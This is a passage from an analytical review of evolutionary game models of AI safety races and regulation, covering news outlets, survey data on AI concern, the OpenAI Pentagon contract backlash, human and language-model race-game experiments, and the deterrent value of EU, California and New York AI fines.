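Whether the population cycles or collapses depends on where it starts. In one pair of runs, the cost of safety was half the benefit from adoption, and the four kinds of user were equally common at first. The population cycled when 50% of developers were safe at the start but collapsed when 45% were.

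The formulas explain why five percentage points can matter so much. At this cost, the share of safe developers grows only once 62.5% of users read the careful outlet. Only 25% read it at the start, so the share of safe developers fell at first, while readership grew because users still did better by reading it than by choosing the alternatives. Readership had to reach 62.5% before the share of safe developers fell below about 30%, and with the lower starting share it didn't.

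Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried more than a million starting mixes with a safety cost of a quarter of the benefit, and 38.6% of them collapsed. (Their printed equations have an extra factor that ordinary replicator dynamics lacks. It affects how fast each habit spreads, so the exact percentage may depend on it, but it doesn't change where the population can settle.)

Simulations of 100 users and 50 developers were more encouraging. Even those that began in complete collapse consistently recovered, because players occasionally tried something new and chance also helped. The paper calls its selection strength of 1 strong, but the payoffs are so small that a user who never adopts still has a 47% chance of copying a reader who earns 0.13 less. It also reports similar results with stronger selection, as long as players experiment often enough.

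High costs can prevent cooperation whatever the starting conditions. With an outlet that is right 90% of the time, developers can't gain from being safe if safety costs more than 80% of the benefit from adoption, even if everybody reads the outlet. In the large-population runs, cooperation broke down when safety cost around 60% of that benefit. With the user payoffs above, following the outlet is never a user's best choice if it costs more than 0.21, about half of what a safe product is worth.

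### Journalists and regulators together

The careful outlet in that model always investigates. Balabanova and colleagues treat journalists and other commentators as a population of their own, who can investigate at a cost $c_I$ or guess. A correct report earns a commentator a reputational benefit $b_I$, and a wrong one costs it $c_w$. Guesses are wrong with probability $p_w$. If a share y of users follow commentators and the rest never adopt AI, investigating pays when

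$$y\,p_w(b_I+c_w)>c_I$$

Investigating is therefore worthwhile for commentators only if enough users follow them. Suppose half of all guesses are wrong, an investigation costs 0.5 and a mistake costs 1. If all users follow commentators, any reputational benefit makes investigating worthwhile. If only half do, the benefit must exceed 1. If an investigation costs 5, the benefit must exceed 9 even when all users follow commentators.

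Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they all investigate developers, an unsafe developer sells nothing, so developers are safe, and regulators stop enforcing because there is nobody to catch. This state is stable if investigating pays and sales are worth more than safety costs. (The paper's list of stable states names one with unsafe developers instead, but its own table of stability conditions supports this one.)

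If commentators investigate regulators, trust becomes conditional, as in Alalawi and colleagues' model. Full cooperation is then stable under the same conditions as in that model, provided that investigating is worthwhile for the commentators. When enforcement is too expensive for full cooperation to be stable this way, coverage of developers can still lead them to comply.

News coverage can replace a regulator or keep one honest, depending on whether it covers developers or regulators. Replacing the regulator is risky. At the values the paper uses for large populations, the regulator would not return if commentators later stopped investigating, because it would gain at most 0.25 by stepping in and enforcement costs at least 0.5.

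The model's assumptions are also more favorable to journalism than those of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model. Getting information doesn't lower users' payoffs, and users can't adopt AI without it, so nobody free-rides on the people who read the news. Free-riding drove the cycle in their model.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles in a single round. Commentators investigated if the reputational benefit was high enough, and developers acted safely more often when commentators investigated developers rather than regulators.

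### Do frightened people stop using AI?

These models assume that developers with bad reputations lose customers. Li and colleagues, for example, find that more companies produce true information as the reputational loss from falsehoods rises from 4 to 16. Surveys provide little evidence that fear alone causes losses that large.

The table sets a series on concern from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) beside figures on use from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*:

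| Year | US adults more concerned than excited about AI | US adults who have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Concern rose sharply from 38% in 2022 but then stayed level while ChatGPT use more than doubled. (The question about ChatGPT changed slightly in 2026.) The differences between age groups also don't fit the idea that worried consumers are rejecting AI. Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48% compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, yet adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT.

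About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of privacy and accuracy, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Fears also play a part, as 45% of non-users gave inaccurate information as a major reason in the same survey's detailed figures (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a more direct comparison, because it breaks down people's expectations by how much they use AI:

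| | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to harm the country overall | 54% | 29% |
| Expect AI to harm privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |
| Expect AI to harm children's safety online | 66% | 55% |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |

People who are generally pessimistic about AI are less likely to use it, though the survey can't show which causes which. Pessimism may lead people to avoid AI, or using AI may reassure them. Fear for privacy, which is closer to fear of misuse, is equally common among heavy users and non-users. Between the Annenberg surveys of early spring and summer 2026, the share of respondents who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, but the share expecting AI to harm the country didn't rise.

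None of these surveys isolates fear of misuse, and they all cover the United States. Still, heavy users who want more regulation put pressure on developers as voters while supporting them as customers. Most of these users also seem to want regulation without trusting the regulator, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

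### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

A scandal involving one company is a better test than general anxiety because customers can switch to a rival. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the US military's classified networks. Hours earlier, Anthropic had turned down a similar deal because its terms did not explicitly ban mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that can strike without human oversight. The government said it was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026).

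The next day, the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295%, Ekpotu (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775%, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular iPhone app, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

OpenAI's contract already limited surveillance, but the limits were tied to existing law. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published additional wording. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) now rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and under it, intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. OpenAI presented the change as making its principles clearer, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according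 to *OpenAI changes course on Pentagon deal following backlash, sloppy launch*.

Lost customers probably didn't force the change. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* recorded a 3% rise in ChatGPT's daily users worldwide on 2 March, and put its mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) put the boycott at more than 2.5 million people. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 900 million weekly users cited in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, with news that is right 90% of the time, so small a share of readers could make a precaution worthwhile only if it cost less than about 0.2% of the benefit from adoption.

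One explanation is that OpenAI gave up little by making the change. It kept the contract, and by its own account the Pentagon had no plans for such surveillance. Another is that bad publicity hurts a company in ways the model leaves out. Altman told staff that the backlash had been "really painful", and an AI company has to keep its employees as well as its customers.

OpenAI changed the wording of a contract, and wording is easier to observe than conduct. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that nobody had yet formally signed the revised version, and The Intercept (2026) found that the company's shifting explanations raised further doubts. As with voluntary pledges, outsiders may never learn whether anyone breaks the new terms, especially when the work is classified.

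The case doesn't fit the models in two ways. The boycotters mostly objected to what the military might do to other people, whereas users in the models react only to harm to themselves. The government also punished a company for refusing to loosen its safeguards, while in the models it punishes unsafe developers.

Customers partly made up for that. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to websites rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, and was still 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low*. A reputation for restraint can evidently bring in customers for more than a few days, though Claude's share was very small to begin with.

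### When the coverage is wrong

Some coverage of the same boycott was misleading. Ekpotu wrote that the contract had cost OpenAI "millions of its loyal customers in a single weekend", but a 295% rise in uninstalls may be a small number of people if few usually uninstall the app.

False alarms matter in the model because they take sales away from safe developers. At 90% accuracy, one in ten readers who meet a safe developer turns it down. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume that the careful outlet is equally likely to be wrong about safe and unsafe developers, and leave bias for future work. It's fairly easy to add. If the outlet recognises a safe developer with probability a and an unsafe one with probability d, safety pays when

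$$r>\frac{c_C}{(a+d-1)\,b_C}$$

An outlet that condemns every developer has a = 0 and d = 1, which makes the bracket zero, so it gives developers no more reason to be safe than the outlet that guesses. The same happens when a scandal at one company makes people avoid all AI products, because safe and unsafe developers then lose the same sales.

The three outlets below illustrate milder bias. They are equally informative (a + d = 1.6 for each), and the payoff lost to safety is again a fifth of the benefit. The other payoffs are the same as those used for the cycle.

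| Outlet | Right about safe developers | Right about unsafe developers | Readers needed | Developers safe at balance | Reading beats never adopting if more than this share are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 60% | 100% | 33% | 78% | 21% |
| Even-handed | 80% | 80% | 33% | 82% | 44% |
| Trusting | 100% | 60% | 33% | 90% | 51% |

The alarmist outlet leaves developers least safe at equilibrium, even though it identifies every unsafe one. Its readers miss 40% of the good products, so they stop consulting it sooner and adopt everything instead. But it is the best of the three outlets when most developers are unsafe, because its readers are never harmed and so have a reason to keep consulting it. The trusting outlet works well when most developers are safe but is nearly useless when most are unsafe.

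Fear affects which outlet people choose. With these payoffs, readers do better with the alarmist outlet than with the trusting one if fewer than two thirds of developers are safe. If readers fear twice as much harm from an unsafe product, they prefer the alarmist outlet until 80% of developers are safe. Even at that point, the outlet tells its readers to avoid 40% of them.

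## Experiments with people and language models in the race game

Most of the results so far come from equations or from simulated developers that copy one another. To find out what people do in a race, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and paired them at random. Each player ran a company that competed for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 players, because many of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

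The game had no regulator, no victims outside the pair and no reputation that a player could carry into another race, so it can't test fear of misuse. It is relevant to the opposing fear, of falling behind, and to how people respond to a risk that only they face.

### The race that people played

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half steps. Players also earned points in every round, according to the payoff table at the start of the discussion of these models. After the fifth round and each later round, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

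Players who won or tied could lose all their points if they had developed unsafely. The researchers set a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, someone who was unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race kept their earnings no matter how often they had been unsafe.

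The table shows what a player earns on average. The last row is a new calculation from the same rules.

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, against always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once and then safe, against always safe | 109 | 102 | 97 |

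Two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones at the higher risk levels. But one unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it adds only about a 12% risk of losing everything, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Such a rival is therefore easy to exploit at all three risk levels.

### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they acted unsafely.

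Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Someone who was unsafe that often and won had about a 34% chance of losing everything in the first condition and 50% in the second, so the difference in risk should have been noticeable. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true gap in unsafe choices between the conditions is unlikely to exceed about eight percentage points in either direction. The gamble people picked also had almost no relation to how they played.

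After seeing these results, the researchers added the 10% condition, where players were unsafe 64.0% of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate was higher than at the other two levels, but the differences were only just significant (p = 0.049 for each, after correction for multiple comparisons). However, the researchers ran the three conditions at different times, and 69% of the players in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In a regression that adjusts for nationality and allows for paired players influencing each other, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

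People may respond a little to a private risk, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do. The result is discouraging for policies that rely on increasing an unlikely private loss. It is less relevant to fines, which can also apply to a developer that loses the race.

### People followed their rivals

After the results refuted their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. The coefficient in their fullest regression is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just been safe and was in an average position, this means a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development becomes about 65% if the rival was unsafe in the previous round.

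The effect is less certain in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which gives every pair its own baseline. The coefficient drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the same player would go from 50% to 57%. The larger estimate may still be right. Strangers paired at random have no particular reason to resemble each other at the start, so if some pairs are unsafe throughout, the players have probably influenced each other, and a separate baseline for each pair leaves part of that influence out of the estimate.

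Fernández Domingos and Han also find support in experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which people often copy the other player's last move. Because the pattern fits a large existing literature, it deserves more confidence than a surprising result from one dataset would.

Even so, a rival's last move leaves most behaviour unexplained. A later reanalysis of the same data used a program to predict people's next choice from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. Its balanced accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

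### Were people afraid of falling behind?

The "falling behind" in the paper's title refers to a second exploratory result, which is much less certain than the first. When both players had been safe in the previous round, unsafe development was less common among players who were further ahead (a coefficient of −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113).

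It also changes sign. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After an unsafe move, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe development again. This may be partly because people who prefer unsafe development get ahead by choosing it. The data don't support a general rule that falling behind makes people act unsafely.

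Fernández Domingos and Han state that both results are exploratory and that neither establishes cause and effect. When researchers choose what to test after seeing the data, they have many chances to find something by luck. The reaction to rivals is still a reasonable working hypothesis, because its p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a correction for about two dozen tests. The effect of race position, with a p-value of 0.048, would not remain significant after a correction for two, and should be tested again with a new sample.

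Even if the position effect is real, it needn't involve fear. Losers in this game face no risk, and an unsafe choice always earns 1.4 points more in the round, so anyone who expects to lose should choose unsafe development for the extra points. Unlike a losing player, a company that has fallen behind can still face lawsuits, fines or a disaster of its own. The players explained their choices in a survey afterwards, but the paper doesn't analyse their answers.

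Players who fall behind in this game can't quit either, and there is no penalty for staying in the race. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the possibility that competitors who learn they are far behind will give up the prize, which lowers the risk. The experiment leaves out this possibility, one way that falling behind could make development safer. It also had no group without competition for comparison, because every player had exactly one rival.

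### A model fitted after the experiment

Han and colleagues had included a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival, but many people in the experiment started unsafe and then responded to what the other player did. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore built a model with four strategies:

- **Always safe.**
- **Always unsafe.**
- **Conditionally safe:** safe in the first round, then whatever the rival did last.
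- **Conditionally antisocial safe:** unsafe in the first round, then whatever the rival did last.

They worked out what each strategy earns against each of the others, simulating 10,000 races for every pairing that involves a conditional strategy. They then modelled a population using these strategies under the usual imitation rule, with occasional random changes, and calculated how often it would act unsafely in the long run.

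When success strongly affects who gets copied (β = 2), the most common strategy is always being unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting safe and then copying at 90%. Always being safe never does well, because a player can beat it with a single unsafe round.

The conditionally safe strategy does well at 90% partly because losers face no risk. Against a rival that is always unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It earns about 17 points on average and never risks losing them, while a player who matches the rival from the start earns 7.

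These predictions are a long way from what people did:

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe choices with β = 2 | People's unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The researchers got a much better fit by lowering β to 0.01 and letting players switch strategy at random 5% of the time. At that β, a player copies someone who earns 50 points more with a probability of only 62%. But a model this noisy would come fairly close anyway. If players picked one of the four strategies at random, they would be unsafe exactly half the time, because each strategy has a counterpart with safe and unsafe swapped. The model is compatible with the data, but the fit is hardly evidence that people imitate success.

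The researchers made one prediction before collecting the data to test it. The revised model implied that a lower maximum risk would make a clearer difference, so they added the 10% condition. The result went in the predicted direction, but differences between the groups weaken this evidence.

### How language models played the same race

Several of the same researchers then had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the human players with seven models, each racing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's two models were fairly cautious, at 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5.

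The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. These are averages over whole races, except that the human figures start from the second round:

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
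| 90% | 56.4% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Each figure for a model comes from only ten races. The three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. These choices give a pair its highest score in both conditions. Two unsafe players earn 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10% but only 7 when it is 90%, while two safe players earn 59 each. It is unknown whether Opus 5 calculated this. Coordinating was also easier because it played with a copy of itself, which was likely to make the same choice.

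GPT-5.4-nano looks almost human in the table, but the resemblance is only in the average. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last action accounted for 48% of the weight behind its predictions for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51%, although it was unsafe far less often. (Opus 5 scored 43%, but that doesn't show that it reacted to its rival. Both copies simply followed the risk level, so each one's last move predicted the other's next.)

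People also varied much more than copies of the same model did. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. Replacing a sample of people with one language model would therefore remove most of the variety, even if the model matched the human average. A sample drawn from several models would be more varied, but there is no reason to expect its mix of patterns to match the human one.

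### A sentence in the prompt can outweigh the risk

Pham and colleagues also added descriptions of the executive running each company, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised unsafe development by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98.2 for GPT-5.4-nano. Changing the actual risk had changed unsafe development by less than ten points for either model. Among people, measured risk attitude had made almost no difference.

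These numbers measure different things. The gamble task measured a disposition people already had, while the description told the model what kind of character to play. But the numbers do suggest that if a company let a model like these make decisions about safety, the wording of its instructions could affect those decisions more than the danger itself.

It's hard to know how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Those scores shouldn't be applied to much stronger models such as Opus 5, but they show that a sensible-looking move doesn't prove a model has followed the game.

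### What changed with more than two companies

The race model predicts that extra competitors make a short race less safe. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models, and found no steady trend:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

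This is a weak test of the theory. The study had no matching two-company races and ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Adding companies also lowered what each safe company earned, because the market stayed at 4 points per round and precautions cost each company 1. Three safe companies earn about 0.33 each per round, four earn nothing, and five lose 0.2 each. A difference between three companies and five could therefore come from the extra rivals, the lower earnings or the longer prompt.

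The results for race position were also mixed. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, and leaders were unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for companies in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is the mechanical effect again, in which unsafe companies become leaders because they are faster. For GPT-5.4-nano, position hardly mattered.

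### Language models as users, developers and regulators

None of these races includes a regulator. In April 2025, Buscemi and colleagues published *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, in which language models played all three roles in Alalawi and colleagues' game. Each game used a single model for every role, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large.

Under conditional trust, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. In a single round, this made GPT-4o more cooperative, as its users adopted AI, its developers complied and its regulators enforced. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large, whose users refused AI while its developers and regulators defected.

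The theory predicts cooperation when enforcement is cheap and a collapse of cooperation when it is expensive. Neither model's behavior consistently matched these predictions. GPT-4o tended to cooperate in both cases, while Mistral Large's cooperation collapsed in both.

The game ran for ten rounds with each model. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, and users showed little trust throughout. Cooperation dipped in the early rounds with Mistral Large and then recovered.

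The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a cautious developer or a strict regulator, under conditional trust with cheap enforcement, where GPT-4o had previously cooperated. In most cases, users now usually refused AI and nobody else cooperated, even though some of the personalities should have encouraged the opposite.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because they describe two models that newer ones have long since overtaken. The models in the 2026 race differed greatly from one another, which gives no reason to expect current models to play the regulation game in the same way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) says that studies of strategic behaviour have typically used plain models following a scripted prompt, and that recent work on reasoning models complicates their findings. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents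 in Games* (2026) acknowledges that its results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model.

A conclusion about regulation shouldn't guide policy if it reverses when researchers switch models. Such games are more useful for finding out how a particular model would act if given a regulator's job, a question Buscemi and colleagues also raise. Those tests should use the model and prompt that the regulator intends to use.

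### Do companies behave like the players?

A person playing for £2 over a few minutes is a poor stand-in for a company spending billions of dollars over several years. Companies also have boards, lawyers and employees who can object. The comparison is most useful for the finding that people respond to what their rivals do, because companies have also put in writing conditions that depend on their rivals' actions.

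According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is similar to copying a rival's last move, but much more hesitant, because OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

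In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates the precautions it will take regardless of what other developers do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards. One executive said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

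This is better evidence for fear of falling behind than anything in the experiment, because here a company gave that fear as a reason. But the fear is slightly different, since the experiment compared players who were already ahead or behind, whereas Anthropic worried about what would happen if it stopped and others didn't. A company in the lead can have that worry as easily as one that is behind, so a policy that helps only the companies that are behind wouldn't remove it.

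Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action, safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone, and tests that couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* found that the company hadn't lowered any existing safeguards, and had promised to match competitors' safeguards where these were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

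Companies can also follow one another towards safety, as in the series of endorsements of a slower pace that Berkowitz reported. But an endorsement requires little sacrifice, while players in the experiment gave up 1.4 points and half a step each time they chose safety. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, yet their proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

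After every round, players in the experiment saw exactly what their rival had done, how far it had got and how much risk it had built up. These companies see their competitors' product launches and published policies, but very little of their testing. They therefore have to react to what they believe about their rivals, and may cut corners because they wrongly think a rival has done so. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because its players never had to guess what their rival had done.

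Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments add monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown. To study fear of misuse, an experiment would also need to harm someone outside the race. Unsafe choices could sometimes take real money from a third person, for example. Some groups would play with no further rules, while in others that person could complain publicly, refuse to buy from the unsafe company or vote for a fine. Comparing the groups would show whether the harm alone makes players more careful, or whether they change only when they face consequences themselves.

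## Penalties in European and American AI law compared with the models

People in the race experiment could lose everything they had earned if they cut corners. Current AI laws put far less at stake. The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York will have similar limits from 1 January 2027. In the models' terms, the three laws look like this:

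| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All providers, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
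| What counts as defecting | Not documenting a model or, for systemic risks, not assessing and reducing them | Breaking one's own safety framework, misleading people about it, or hiding a serious incident | Much the same |
| Who detects it | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to models | Mostly whistleblowers, journalists and the Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General |
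| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the penalty take time? | Yes, through orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Not under SB 53 itself | Possibly, through injunctions |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

### Who has to do what

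The EU rules require every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to document it. If a model is capable enough to pose systemic risks, its provider must also test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers for careless or deliberate breaches, for withholding information, or for refusing to let it examine a model. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made under the EU code of practice.

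California passed SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists fines only for large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them.

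The legislature named malicious use as one of its reasons for the law, but the law covers only a small part of the misuse that people fear. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Everyday fraud is far too small to qualify. Helping somebody build a biological weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs with a model's help appears to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

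New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). They also give the state's financial regulator broad powers to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so New York could make its duties more specific than California's without passing another law.

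### The deterrence sum

A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

$$qF>G$$

where q is the chance that the developer gets caught and fined, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rules. With a cap of 3% and a one-half chance of detection, the expected fine is at most 1.5% of annual turnover, or about five and a half days' sales.

If skipping some tests lets a developer release a model a month earlier, the developer gains overall when the extra profit exceeds 18% of its average monthly sales. If the maximum fine were certain, the threshold would be 36%.

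A fixed cap is much weaker for a large company. The table gives the highest expected fine for one violation by two invented developers, again with a one-half chance of detection:

| Law | Developer with $20 billion in annual sales | Developer with $1 billion in annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $300 million, or 5.5 days' sales | $15 million, or 5.5 days' sales |
| SB 53 | $0.5 million, or 13 minutes' sales | $0.5 million, or 4.4 hours' sales |
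| RAISE Act, later violation | $1.5 million, or 39 minutes' sales | $1.5 million, or 13 hours' sales |

A court might find many violations in one episode, and it's unclear how it would count them. If each day of a breach were a separate violation, the maximum penalty in California for a month-long breach would be $30 million, which is still only 0.15% of the larger developer's annual sales.

California has also tried to improve detection. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state will set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and, starting in 2029, will bar unregistered auditors from certain audits. Better audits could have other benefits, but even raising the chance of detection from a half to certainty would add at most $500,000 to the expected fine for a violation of SB 53. In Europe, the same improvement would add $300 million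 for the larger developer.

### What a fine does to the race

The short race gives a harsher verdict on the 3% cap. Suppose the expected fine takes a share f of everything an unsafe developer wins. By the risk-dominance test, and ignoring sales as before, safety spreads when the setback risk exceeds

$$1-\frac{1}{3s(1-f)}$$

For a speed advantage of 1.5:

| Expected share of winnings lost | Safety spreads above a setback risk of |
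|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 |
| 1.5% | 0.77 |
| 7.5% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 67% | 0.33 |

The 1.5% row represents the European fine if turnover is treated as winnings. This understates the burden on the developer, because a fine on turnover comes out of profit. If profit is a fifth of turnover, the expected fine is 7.5% of profit, which still barely changes the threshold. To eliminate the dilemma zone, the expected fine must be two thirds of the winnings, whatever the speed advantage. If the chance of detection is one half, the fine itself must be four thirds of the winnings.

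The cap is weaker for some companies than for others. If the Commission counts the turnover of a whole corporate group, a conglomerate that gets 5% of its sales from AI could be fined up to 60% of its AI sales. A company that sells only AI can be fined at most 3% of its sales, unless it is small enough for the €15 million figure to apply. The European fine should therefore deter Google's parent company more than a specialist developer.

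### Taking time instead of money

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures are closer to the penalties in the race models, which slow down an unsafe developer.

In the short race, an unsafe developer needs 67 rounds to finish and a safe one needs 100, so an unsafe developer that is ordered to stop for 34 rounds loses the whole prize to its safe rival. If the chance of such an order is one-half, safety spreads above a setback risk of about 0.30. A 3% fine with the same chance of detection leaves the threshold at 0.77. The calculation assumes that orders fall independently on two unsafe rivals, which split the prize if both have to stop. The order pushes the threshold slightly below 0.33, so it would cause a little over-regulation by the developers' own measure of welfare.

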